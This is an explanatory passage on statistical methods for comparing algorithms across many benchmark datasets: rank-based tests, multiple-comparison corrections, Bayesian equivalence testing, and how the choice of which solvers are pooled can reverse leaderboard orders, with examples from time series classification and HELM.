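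TimeMixer's mean of 2,408 is due to training runs that failed to converge on the Exchange dataset. Its average error there was 33,705, while the best of its three runs had an error of 1.40. TimeMixer ranks last on that dataset with either error, so the failure did not affect its average rank. The rank is therefore a better guide than the mean to how well TimeMixer usually performs. But it does not reflect the risk that a training run fails badly, which matters to anyone who plans to train the model without checking the result.

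Ranks also avoid the scale problem of raw means, in which datasets with small errors have little effect. On the BenzeneConcentration dataset, TimeXer's average error was about eleven times DLinear's (0.0915 against 0.0082), but the difference added only 0.006 to TimeXer's overall mean.

### When one large gap should count

Whether a single large win should decide a comparison depends on why it happened and how often it would happen again. Repeated runs can rule out some explanations. iTransformer's advantage on MotorImagery was not due to a lucky run, since its average error was 1.69 and its rivals' best runs had errors between 3.58 and 4.58. TimeMixer's huge error on Exchange did not appear in its best run. Brigato and colleagues saw substantial differences between models only on MotorImagery and BenzeneConcentration, and they recommend that researchers look for more datasets like these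 and study them closely.

Whether a gap could be due to chance also depends on the size of the test set. Suppose dataset 7 in the running example has 1,000 test questions. If the two solvers' mistakes are independent, the standard error of the difference between accuracies of 70% and 90% is about 1.7 points, so the 20-point gap is far too large to be chance. The one-point gaps on the other datasets could be due to chance if their test sets were the same size. With only 20 questions on dataset 7, the standard error would be about 12 points, and the 20-point gap would amount to four questions.

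Wainberg and colleagues describe an extreme case from the 179-classifier study, a dataset with ten examples. The study tested classifiers on four sets of two examples each. Six examples never appeared in these test sets, and two appeared three times each. Getting one of those two right every time instead of wrong raised accuracy by 37.5 percentage points.

Some large differences are real but unimportant. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto give the example of a forecasting model that deliberately smooths over a few isolated outliers, which raises its squared error even though the forecast may follow the underlying pattern better. For a researcher who cares about the trend, the comparison shouldn't depend on those outliers.

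If the gap is real and measures something useful, the choice between B and C depends on how common such datasets will be. C gains 20 points over B on datasets like dataset 7 and loses one point on the others, so it has the higher expected accuracy if more than one future dataset in 21 is like dataset 7. One of the seven datasets in the table is like this, but that is weak evidence about the true rate, because a sample of seven would include at least one such dataset 29% of the time even if the rate were exactly one in 21. A researcher who knows what makes dataset 7 different, such as unusually long documents, can estimate the rate far better from that knowledge than from the table.

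## Testing whether wins and rank gaps could be chance

B scored higher than C on six of the seven datasets in the running example. Two equally good solvers could produce the same split by chance, just as a fair coin sometimes lands heads six times in seven. A significance test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that the solvers do not differ, and gives a *p-value*, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

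The sample size in these tests is the number of datasets, as Demšar stresses. With seven datasets, the sample size is seven, even if each has a million test questions. More questions only make each score more reliable.

### The sign test

The simplest test uses only the number of wins. Its null hypothesis is that each of two solvers is equally likely to win on any dataset, and it assumes that the datasets are independent of each other. The number of wins then follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin. For a solver with *w* wins, where *w* is more than half of *n*, the two-sided p-value is

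$$p=2\sum_{i=w}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}.$$

For B against C, the p-value is 2 × (7 + 1)/128, or 0.125. Two equally good solvers would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight, so B's six wins do not establish that it is better than C. With seven datasets, a solver would have to win all seven for the difference to be significant (p = 0.016). A has four wins and three losses against each of the other solvers, which is as even as seven datasets allow, so p is 1.

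On 20 datasets, a solver needs 15 wins over another for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (p = 0.041), since 14 wins give p = 0.115. For larger samples, Demšar's rule of thumb is about $n/2+\sqrt{n}$ wins. Each tie counts as half a win for each solver, and one tie is dropped if the number of ties is odd. Demšar's thresholds are slightly too low for small samples, apparently because they come from a normal approximation. Demšar lists 11 wins out of 14 and five out of five as significant at the 5% level, but the exact p-values are 0.057 and 0.063.

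Experiments may not be independent when a benchmark reuses datasets. The largest group in *CalArena* had 832 experiments, but these came from 104 datasets, each combined with eight classifiers. To pass the sign test, a method would need to win about 53.5% of the experiments if all 832 were independent, but about 60% if there were only 104 independent results. Berta and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the win rates by *bootstrapping*, or recalculating a number many times on random resamples of the data. For this group they resampled whole datasets, so experiments that shared a dataset stayed together.

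### Counting only the significant wins

Some researchers first run a statistical test on each dataset and then count only the significant wins, reasoning that the others may be luck. Demšar argues that this makes the comparison less reliable. Suppose one algorithm beats another on all of 1,000 independent datasets, but never by a significant margin. The count of significant wins would be zero to zero, even though 1,000 wins in a row could not all be luck.

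Counting only the wins that are too large to be chance can also reverse a result. If each dataset in the running example has 1,000 test questions, only C's 20-point win on dataset 7 qualifies, so B goes from beating C six wins to one to losing zero to one. The new count may still be useful for showing where a difference is certain, but it measures something different from what the sign test measures.

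### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The sign test ignores how large each win is. The paired t-test includes the margins by comparing the average difference between two solvers with its standard error. Demšar advises against it for most such comparisons. It requires differences that are comparable across datasets, and with fewer than about 30 datasets it also requires them to be normally distributed. A single outlier can also weaken it. For B and C, the mean difference is two points in C's favor and the standard error is three points, so the t-statistic is only 0.67. A larger win for C on dataset 7 would raise the standard error along with the mean, so the statistic could not rise above 1 however large the win. Significance on seven datasets requires about 2.45.

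Demšar recommends the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* instead. We rank the differences between the two solvers by size, ignoring which solver won, from 1 for the smallest to *n* for the largest. Equal differences share the average of their ranks. We then add up the ranks of the datasets each solver won, and the test statistic is the smaller sum.

In the running example, B's six one-point wins each get rank 3.5, the average of ranks 1 to 6, and C's 20-point win gets rank 7. The rank sums are 21 for B and 7 for C. If each difference were equally likely to favor either solver, a split at least this uneven would occur 36% of the time. The Wilcoxon test gives weaker evidence for B than the sign test did because C's only win is the largest. It would give the same p-value if C had won by two points instead of 20, since that win would still rank seventh.

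The two tests favor different solvers when comparing A and B. A has four wins to B's three, but A's wins are the four smallest differences, so the rank sums are 10 for A and 18 for B. Neither result is close to significant.

The Wilcoxon test is usually more powerful than the sign test, meaning that it is more likely to detect a real difference. Demšar compares the decision-tree program C4.5 with a version that has one tuned setting. The tuned version won 11 of 14 datasets, counting two ties as one win, which falls just short of significance on the exact sign test. The Wilcoxon test does find a significant difference, because the tuned version's losses were mostly small. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and with 14 datasets the smaller sum must be 21 or less to be significant. Demšar also drew 1,000 random sets of ten datasets from a collection of 40 and ran several tests on each. The Wilcoxon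 test gave lower p-values than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was the weakest.

This extra power depends on the Wilcoxon test's null hypothesis that the differences come from a distribution symmetric around zero, so a significant result may reflect a lopsided distribution rather than a better solver. The differences between B and C, six of +1 and one of −20, do not look symmetric. The test also requires that differences on different datasets can be meaningfully ranked by size, which is doubtful when the datasets use different metrics. The sign test requires neither symmetry nor a ranking by size, so it is safer for a table with mixed metrics.

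### The Friedman test

With three solvers there are three pairs to test, and with ten there are 45. If all the solvers were equally good, some of these pairs would probably still look significant by luck. Demšar therefore recommends starting with a single test on the whole table. The *Friedman test* works on average ranks. Its null hypothesis is that the solvers are equivalent, so that every possible order of them is equally likely on each dataset. All the average ranks should then be close to the middle rank, $(k+1)/2$, and the statistic measures how far they spread from it:

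$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bar r_i^{\,2}-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

The average ranks in the running example are 1.857 for A, 1.714 for B and 2.429 for C, which give a Friedman statistic of 2.0. If the solvers are equally good, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.37. This approximation is meant for more than about ten datasets and five solvers, so an exact p-value is better for a table this small, and it is 0.49. Iman and Davenport's corrected statistic, which Demšar prefers because the original is too conservative, gives 0.40. By all three calculations, equally good solvers would often produce average ranks at least this far apart.

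With only two solvers, the Friedman test is the same as the sign test. Like the sign test, it doesn't require scores to be comparable across datasets, and it ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

### The Nemenyi test and the critical difference

A significant Friedman result means that some solvers differ, but not which ones. The *Nemenyi test* compares every pair. Two solvers differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

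$$CD=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the gap between two average ranks when all orders of the solvers are equally likely. The multiplier *q* grows with the number of solvers because, with more pairs, it is more likely that some pair will end up far apart by chance. At the 5% level, *q* is 1.960 for two solvers, 2.343 for three and 3.164 for ten.

In the running example the critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/42), or about 1.25. The largest gap, 0.71 between B and C, is smaller than that. Researchers would usually skip this test because the Friedman test was not significant, but here neither test finds a significant difference. Each of the three solvers was "best" by one of the summaries in the first section, but seven datasets are not enough to establish any of those results.

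The Friedman and Nemenyi tests can disagree near the threshold. Suppose 21 datasets had produced the same pattern, with each of the seven results occurring three times. The average ranks would not change, but the Friedman statistic would be 6.0, just above the 5% threshold of 5.99. The Nemenyi critical difference would be 0.723, still just above the largest gap of 0.714. Researchers could conclude that the solvers are not all equivalent, but not which ones differ. Demšar found this in a few cases out of a thousand and attributes it to the lower power of the Nemenyi test.

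A sign test on the same 21 datasets would give much stronger evidence of a difference, with 18 wins for B, three for C and a p-value of 0.0015. The Nemenyi test doesn't detect this difference because its standard error assumes that all orders of the three solvers are equally likely. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, call this assumption untenable, since researchers run the test only after the Friedman test has rejected it. They recommend testing each pair with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test instead, which also keeps the other solvers in the pool from affecting the result.

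### Reading a critical difference diagram

Demšar introduced a diagram that shows average ranks and test results together. It is now the standard way to present comparisons of time series classifiers. A horizontal axis shows average rank, with the best ranks on the right, and a line leads from each solver's name to its position. Thick bars join groups of solvers that do not differ significantly. A separate bar above the axis shows the length of the critical difference.

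Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5 on 14 datasets. Their average ranks are 1.964 with two settings tuned, 2.000 with only the first tuned, 2.893 with only the second, and 3.143 with neither. The Friedman test is significant at the 5% level, but no pair differs significantly, because the best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart and the critical difference is 1.25. At the 10% level, the critical difference falls to 1.12, and the untuned version is significantly worse than the two best. The diagram then has two overlapping bars, one joining the three best versions and the other joining the third-best and the untuned version.

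The overlap means that there are too few data to place the third version in one group or the other. Demšar calls it nonsense to say that it belongs to both, since a solver can't be as good as each of two solvers that differ in performance. A bar connecting two solvers is not evidence that they are equally good. With few datasets, the critical difference may be so large that the bar covers the whole diagram.

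Many recent diagrams keep the axis of average ranks but draw the bars from the results of Wilcoxon tests on each pair of solvers. These diagrams have no single critical difference, so the reader can't judge significance from the distance between two solvers on the axis. The bars depend partly on the sizes of the margins, which don't affect the solvers' positions.

### The Holm procedure

Testing pairs one by one brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With three pairs, each p-value must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. This keeps the chance of even one false claim at 5% or less, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

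The *Holm procedure* gives the same guarantee and never detects fewer differences. Researchers sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and treat that pair and all remaining pairs as not significant.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues published Wilcoxon p-values for all ten pairs of five time series classifiers on 108 datasets. The four pairs that include ResNet, the weakest classifier, have p-values of about 0.0001 or less, so their differences are clearly significant. The table shows the other six pairs.

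| Pair | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | No |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.0489 | Procedure has stopped | No |
| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.1549 | Procedure has stopped | No |
| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.7452 | Procedure has stopped | No |

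The third and fourth pairs would each be significant if tested alone. MultiROCKET beat H-InceptionTime on 60 datasets and lost on 36, with a mean gain of 1.3 points, but the study's diagram joins the two with a bar because the study corrected for testing ten pairs. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues object to such corrections partly for this reason. They also point out that a consistent correction would have to count every version of an algorithm that its developers discarded, which is rarely feasible.

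Researchers lose less power if they decide in advance to compare everything with one reference solver, because they then run $k-1$ tests instead of $k(k-1)/2$. The natural reference in Demšar's example is the untuned C4.5. The Holm procedure finds the two best versions significantly better than it at the 5% level (p = 0.016 against a threshold of 0.017, and 0.019 against 0.025), while the Nemenyi test detects no significant differences. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for studies that need to compare every pair.

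### A correction to a published benchmark

Software makes these tests easy to run, but their results are easy to misread. In 2017, a benchmark of methods that train on data from other projects to predict which parts of a program contain bugs was corrected within months of publication. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University had noticed that one method scored higher than another on all three products in a group of test data but had a worse rank score.

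Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017), in *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, traced the problem to their implementation of the Nemenyi test. They had used a function from an R package and assumed that the matrix it returned contained average ranks. It actually contained the gaps between average ranks, divided by their standard error and multiplied by √2. For one collection of 62 datasets and 135 combinations of method and classifier, average ranks run from 1 to 135, but the returned values can't exceed 27. Many methods therefore seemed too close to separate, and the benchmark grouped them together. Checking the mean would have revealed the error, since the average ranks of 135 solvers always have a mean of 68.

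The top method stayed first after the correction, but its rank score fell from a perfect 1.0 to 0.917. Cross-validation, which trains on data from the same project, moved from the middle of the table to a close second. The classifiers that most often worked best changed from decision trees and logistic regression to naive Bayes.

The correction also seems to contain an error. It gives a critical difference of about 1.26 for the 135 combinations and 62 datasets, but the square root in the formula is 7.0 for those numbers, and multiplying it by *q* gives roughly 30 places. The corrected ranking starts a new group wherever two neighboring methods are more than a critical difference apart, so if it used 1.26, it separates many methods that the test can't tell apart.

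### On how many datasets is a solver better?

The tests so far estimate which solver would do better in general, which assumes that the datasets are a fair sample. *Replicability analysis* concerns only the datasets at hand. It uses a separate p-value for each dataset to estimate on how many datasets one solver is truly better, and to identify them. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, adapted it from other sciences, where researchers use it to check whether a finding holds up across several studies.

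Counting the datasets with p below 0.05 overstates how many show a real difference. If two solvers were equally good on all of 100 independent datasets, about five would still show a significant difference, and the chance of at least one would be 99.4%. Demšar objected that counting only significant wins misses small but consistent advantages. Dror and colleagues add that some of the significant wins are false.

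Their method tests the null hypothesis that the solver is better on fewer than *u* of the *N* datasets. Researchers start at $u=1$ and raise *u* until they can no longer reject the hypothesis. The last *u* for which they rejected it is a lower bound on the number of datasets where the solver is better, with at most a 5% chance that the bound is too high. To test each hypothesis, they set aside the $u-1$ smallest p-values and combine the rest. The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number that remain. Fisher's method sums the logarithms of all the remaining p-values. It often detects more but requires the datasets to be independent, which is hard to verify for collections of text.

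Suppose the p-values on five datasets are 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. Simple counting gives four significant datasets. With the Bonferroni method, the combined p-values are 0.005 for at least one dataset, 0.032 for at least two and 0.06 for at least three, so the bound is two. With Fisher's method, the p-value is 0.011 for at least three and 0.065 for at least four, so the bound is three. The Holm procedure identifies only the first two datasets. We can therefore establish that a solver is better on at least three datasets without identifying the third.

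### What a p-value leaves out

A p-value of 0.03 means that if the solvers were equal, there would be a 3% chance of data at least this extreme. It does not mean that there is a 97% chance that one solver is better, though researchers usually want the probability that one solver is better given the data. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, make this their main objection to significance tests and recommend that machine learning researchers abandon them. Demšar, whose earlier paper had made these tests standard in the field, is a co-author.

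They also object that no two solvers are ever exactly equal, so the null hypothesis is always false and a researcher with enough datasets can reject it however small the difference. A solver with a true win rate of 52% would typically reach significance on the sign test after about 2,400 datasets. The winning margins can also be negligible. If one solver had a higher accuracy than another on 80 of 100 datasets, the p-value would be about one in a billion, even if every win were by 0.01 points.

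The p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, and the two can't be separated afterward. Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on a hepatitis dataset, using repeated splits into training and test data. The p-value was 0.077 with 15 of the 100 results and 0.048, which is significant, with all 100, although nearly all the differences were smaller than one percentage point.

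A large p-value doesn't show that two solvers are equal either. On another dataset the same two classifiers had a p-value of 0.622, and almost all the differences were smaller than one point, so the classifiers really did seem equivalent. On a third dataset the p-value was 0.598, but the differences varied much more, and the results were compatible with a real gap in either direction.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues still report a Wilcoxon p-value for each pair, but only to describe how strongly the results on the benchmark differ, without making any claim about new datasets.

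### The Bayesian signed-rank test

Benavoli and colleagues replace the null hypothesis of exact equality with a *region of practical equivalence*, a range of differences too small to matter. For classification accuracy, they suggest a range of one percentage point in either direction. They then calculate the probabilities that the first solver is better by more than this margin, that the second is, and that the two are practically equivalent.

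Their counterpart to the Wilcoxon test starts from the difference $z_i$ between the two solvers on each dataset. A computer gives the datasets random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, which represent uncertainty about how common datasets of each kind are. It takes every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, and averages the two differences. With a band from $-r$ to $r$, the weight of evidence for equivalence is

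$$\theta_e=\sum_i\sum_j w_iw_j\,\mathbf{1}\{|z_i+z_j|\le 2r\},$$

and the pairs whose average lies above or below the band give the weights for the two solvers. The computer repeats this with 150,000 sets of random weights. The reported probability of each outcome is the share of repetitions in which it had the largest weight. The calculation also includes one artificial dataset with a difference of zero and half the usual weight, which serves as the prior. Moving that artificial difference to either extreme changed the results by only a few percentage points at most. Unlike the Wilcoxon test, the method doesn't assume a symmetric distribution.

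Benavoli and colleagues applied both tests to five classifiers on 54 datasets. The table shows four of the ten pairs, with the one-point band. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are refinements of naive Bayes, and J48 is a decision tree with a "grafted" variant.

| First and second classifier | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, AODE | below 0.001 | 0% | 10% | 90% |
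| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 23% | 0% | 77% |

The first two pairs are both highly significant on the Wilcoxon test, but only one has a difference large enough to matter in practice. The last two are both far from significant. One of these is very probably equivalent, while the other almost certainly differs, though the data do not show which classifier is better.

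Bayesian methods still require a choice of model. The Bayesian signed-rank test uses only the average difference on each dataset. Benavoli and colleagues prefer a hierarchical model, which also uses the variation between repeated runs but takes minutes rather than a second to fit. The two mostly agree, but the signed-rank test gives a 91% probability that AODE is better than J48, while the hierarchical model gives 46%, with 51% for equivalence.

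### Who chooses the width of the band?

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues ran the Bayesian signed-rank test on ROCKET and InceptionTime, the pair with a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.155. ROCKET had won on 58 of the 108 datasets, tied on seven and lost on 43, with a mean gain of 0.4 points. The Bayesian test gave a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better and 17.3% that the two are practically equivalent, which leaves 5% for InceptionTime. These probabilities are more useful than "not significant" to someone choosing between the two. The 77.7% is still below the 95% that Benavoli and colleagues suggest for a firm decision, so the two tests do not contradict each other.

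Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues do not state how wide their band was. The 17.3% is hard to interpret without the width, because widening the band can only raise the probability of equivalence. The researchers running the comparison choose the width, and they may have developed one of the solvers.

The choice of band width can decide the result. In the running example, if we leave out the small prior, any band narrower than one point gives an 87.5% probability that B is better than C and 12.5% that C is better. With a band of exactly one point, B's six wins all fall inside it, so the probabilities become 87.5% for practical equivalence, 12.5% for C and 0% for B. Researchers can avoid choosing a width to suit the results by fixing it before they see them, or they can report the probabilities for several widths.

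Even a band fixed in advance requires judgment, since a point of accuracy is a bigger improvement at 98% than at 50%. Benavoli and colleagues say that other fields may need a different width from their one point. A table that mixes accuracy with other metrics would need a separate band for each, and the signed-rank test would still have to average differences across metrics. The sign-based version of the test avoids that averaging by counting only how many datasets fall above, inside or below their bands.

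## How a third solver can reverse the order of two others

In the running example, with C included, B has a better average rank than A, 1.71 against 1.86. Without C, A would have the better average rank, 1.43 against 1.57, because it beat B on four of the seven datasets. The scores of A and B are the same in both cases.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the order of two solvers not depend on any third solver. Average rank does not meet this requirement, and neither do pairwise wins, the mean win rate or the Borda count, which always put the solvers in the same order as average rank. Mean accuracy meets it, since B's mean is 78.0 and A's is 76.6 whatever other solvers are in the pool.

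### Why the order changes

C affects A and B differently only on datasets where it finishes between them. On datasets 1 to 4 it comes last and changes neither rank. On dataset 7 it comes first, and both drop one place. On datasets 5 and 6 the order is B, C, A, so C pushes A from second to third and leaves B in first. Without C, A's ranks over the seven datasets add up to one less than B's. Adding C raises A's total by three and B's by one, which puts B ahead by one.

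The same count works for any pool. Let $w_A$ be the number of datasets on which A beats B, and $w_B$ the number on which B beats A. For each third solver *l*, let $b_l$ be the number of datasets on which *l* finishes below B and above A, and $a_l$ the number on which it finishes below A and above B. Without ties,

$$\bar r_A-\bar r_B=\frac{1}{n}\Big[(w_B-w_A)+\sum_{l}(b_l-a_l)\Big].$$

A positive value means that B has the better average rank. In the running example it is (3 − 4 + 2)/7, or 1/7.

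A third solver can help B only on datasets that B wins, so $b_l$ can't exceed $w_B$. With *m* extra solvers, B can overtake A only if $(m+1)w_B>w_A$. One extra solver can therefore reverse a result of 4 to 3, as C does, or even 12 to 8. If B won only one of 20 datasets, it would take at least 19 extra solvers to put B ahead, and if B won none, no number would be enough.

First-place counts also depend on the pool, but adding a similar solver affects them in the opposite direction from average ranks. Suppose the researchers add a near-copy of A that scores 0.1 points more than A on datasets 1 and 2 and 0.1 points less on the other five. The copy takes two of A's four first places, but it improves A's average rank relative to B's because it finishes between A and B on datasets 3 and 4.

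| Pool | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | First places of A | First places of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1.43 | 1.57 | 4 | 3 |
| A, B, C | 1.86 | 1.71 | 4 | 2 |
| A, B, C, near-copy of A | 2.14 | 2.29 | 2 | 2 |

The lead on average rank changes hands with each addition, and the near-copy leaves A and B level on first places.

### Is the third solver really irrelevant?

There is a case for letting C affect the order of A and B. On datasets 5 and 6, B beats A by two points, so C fits between them. On datasets 1 to 4, A beats B by only one point, and no solver falls between them. The average rank gives B extra credit for its wider wins, and B also has the higher mean accuracy. The number of solvers that score between A and B thus serves as a measure of the gap between their scores.

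However, the rank gap between two solvers depends on how many others scored between them. B's largest win over A is by ten points on dataset 7, but C scored above both there and adds nothing to B's lead in rank. Score differences are a better measure when all the datasets use the same metric. If the metrics differ, ranks within the pool may be the only common scale, and the result then depends heavily on who chose the solvers.

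### Pools and significance tests

The Nemenyi test compares the gap between two average ranks with a critical difference, and the pool of solvers affects both. Benavoli and colleagues give three examples of this in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* They note that statisticians have pointed out the problem since the 1960s, but most textbooks on such tests ignore it.

The first example has two classifiers, X and Y, on 20 datasets. X has an accuracy of 50% on the first ten datasets and 80% on the other ten, while Y has 80% and then 50%. The t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give a p-value of 1, so they provide no evidence of a difference. Benavoli and colleagues then add three more classifiers. On the first ten datasets, all three score between X and Y, at 55%, 60% and 65%. On the other ten, one scores below both X and Y and two score above both. Each added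 classifier separates the pair on ten datasets, always with Y on top, so the gap in average rank grows from 0 to 30/20, or 1.5. The threshold for five classifiers on 20 datasets is about 1.4, so the difference between X and Y is significant under the average-rank test. With only two of the added classifiers, the gap would be 1.0 and the threshold about 1.08, so the difference would not be significant.

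In the second example, the test based on average ranks makes the opposite error and usually misses a real difference. Scores vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 1, and Y's average is 1.5 higher than X's. Three other solvers have averages far above both. On 20 datasets, the sign test detects the difference between X and Y 94% of the time, but the average-rank test detects it only 4.6% of the time.

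The three strong solvers almost never finish between X and Y, so they don't affect the gap between the two average ranks. They do raise the critical difference, because the standard error in the formula is √5 times as large for five solvers as for two. Y has to beat X on 15 of the 20 datasets for a significant result in the sign test, but with five solvers it has to beat X on all 20 for the gap to reach the critical difference. Y beats X on about 86% of datasets, so it does so on all 20 less than 5% of the time. These figures include no correction for multiple comparisons. With a correction for all ten pairs, the critical difference is 1.4, and even beating X on every dataset would not be enough, because the gap can't exceed 1 when the other three always finish on top.

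The third example uses seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. In a pool with J48 and AODE, hidden naive Bayes leads naive Bayes by 0.76 in average rank, which is significant because the threshold is about 0.66. If grafted J48 replaces AODE, the lead falls to 0.61 and is no longer significant. Benavoli and colleagues found a significant difference in seven of the ten pools of four that contain this pair, nine of the ten pools of five, and three of the five pools of six. The Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the pair in every pool.

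Most comparisons were more stable. Only four of the 21 pairs of classifiers had a verdict that changed with the pool.

### Weakened versions of one's own method

Researchers can exploit this dependence without reporting any false numbers. In an example that Benavoli and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer, a paper proposes a new method and tests it alongside several weaker versions of it and an existing method. On datasets where the new method wins, the weaker versions may also beat the existing method, pushing it down several places. Where the new method loses, the weaker versions finish below it and don't change either method's rank.

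Suppose the new method beats the existing one on 8 of 20 datasets and loses on the other 12. If only these two are compared, the existing method has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Adding one weaker version that behaves as described puts the new method ahead, 1.6 against 1.8. With ten weaker versions, the new method still averages 1.6, but the existing one averages 5.4. The gap of 3.8 exceeds the Nemenyi critical difference of 3.73, so the new method counts as significantly better under that test, even though it lost to the existing method on 12 of the 20 datasets.

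Researchers often have a good reason to test weaker versions, since removing one component at a time shows which components matter. They can avoid the distortion by reporting those versions in a separate table and ranking only the complete methods.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues found similar reversals with published results for time series classifiers on 108 datasets. DrCIF classifies a series using features of its intervals, and InceptionTime is a deep neural network. InceptionTime had a better average rank than DrCIF when the pool included ResNet, a weaker neural network. When STSF, a weaker interval method, replaced ResNet, DrCIF had the better average rank, and the difference between the two became significant.

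They then simulated deliberate manipulation by creating weakened versions of DrCIF and another strong classifier, TS-CHIEF. They made each version by averaging the classifier's accuracies with those of Catch22, which is less accurate. When they replaced the weakened TS-CHIEF in the pool with the weakened DrCIF, the original DrCIF overtook the original TS-CHIEF, and the difference between them also became significant.

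Such distortions can arise without intent to mislead, for example when researchers who work on one family of methods include more members of that family in their comparisons.

### Why corrected p-values depend on the pool

The significance results in these two reversals came from Wilcoxon tests, which use only the scores of the two solvers being compared. The p-value for DrCIF and InceptionTime was therefore the same in both pools, but the Holm procedure changed whether it counted as significant.

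Holm's threshold for one pair depends on how many of the study's other p-values are larger. In the earlier table of Holm thresholds for five classifiers, the difference between MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.0149. The table below shows the effect of leaving out one of the other three classifiers.

| Classifier left out | Threshold for the pair | Significant at p = 0.0149? |
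|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125 | No |
| ResNet | 0.0125 | No |
| ROCKET | 0.0250 | Yes |
| InceptionTime | 0.0250 | Yes |

Leaving out ResNet has no effect, because the p-values from its comparisons are all smaller than 0.0149. ROCKET and InceptionTime each have two p-values above 0.0149, and removing either classifier halves the number of p-values that count against the pair.

Adding a solver can only tighten the significance threshold for an existing pair or leave it unchanged. Removing one can only loosen the threshold or leave it unchanged, and replacing one solver with another can tighten or loosen it. For a fixed number of solvers, a pair is most likely to be significant when each of the other solvers differs clearly from all the rest, as a weakened variant often does.

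To measure this effect, Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared four classifiers (DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiROCKET) in all 3,876 pools formed by adding four of 19 others. Every pool had eight classifiers and 28 pairs, and the six p-values within the original four never changed. But the pairs that counted as significant among those six did change, forming four different patterns that occurred in 1,876, 1,197, 680 and 123 of the pools. A second group of four classifiers also produced four patterns.

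### Should researchers correct at all?

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues argue against the correction. With it, two studies can have identical results for the same two solvers and reach different verdicts because one study included more competitors. The correction also lowers the risk of false discoveries but raises the risk of missing real differences, and they see no clear reason to prioritize avoiding false discoveries. They add that developers like to claim that a new algorithm is not significantly worse than the best existing one, and that the correction lets developers produce this result by adding enough other algorithms to the comparison.

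Benavoli and colleagues agree that the test for each pair should use only that pair's scores, but they consider a correction for multiple comparisons necessary. Without one, a study of ten equally good solvers would report about two false differences on average.

Which side is right depends on how the researchers chose the pair. Someone who only wants to choose between MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime has one p-value to consider, and ROCKET's results are irrelevant to it. Someone who looks through all the pairs and reports the ones with p-values below 0.05 needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

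Researchers can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the uncorrected p-value for every pair. The Multiple Comparison Matrix, proposed by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, shows these in a grid where no pairwise entry depends on a third solver. If a study needs one rule for all its pairs, the Bonferroni correction is more stable than Holm's because its threshold depends on the number of solvers but not on their scores, though it has less power. The difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, with a p-value of 0.0002, would be significant under Bonferroni in any pool of up to 20 solvers.

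### HELM's change of rule

Stanford's HELM project used the mean win rate for its language-model leaderboards from the start, and Liang and colleagues kept it for HELM Lite even though it depends on which models are in the pool.

Perlitz and colleagues found such a reversal in an early version of HELM, which had 16 groups of tests. The two leading models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, switched places depending on whether the pool included Cohere Medium, a smaller Cohere model.

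They show how this happens with invented scores on three datasets. One model scores 10, 10 and 10, and another scores 12, 12 and 8. The second model wins on two of the three datasets and has the higher mean score. If a third model scores 9 on every dataset, the first two tie, each winning 67% of its pairwise comparisons. Adding a fourth model that scores between 8 and 10 on every dataset puts the first model ahead, 78% to 67%.

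Perlitz and colleagues argue that this will happen often, because smaller versions of a model tend to rank just below the largest one. A developer could also do it on purpose by submitting many copies of a model, each with one extra mistake per group of tests. Perlitz and colleagues don't expect anyone to try this, but they argue that a model's position should improve only if its results do.

HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard that Stanford released in 2025, uses the mean score instead of the mean win rate. According to Gordienko and colleagues, its developers said that the mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small changes in scores. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center behind HELM, also ranks models by mean score on the Arabic-language leaderboard it published that December. The best model with downloadable weights scored 0.786 there, and adding more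 models will not change that score.

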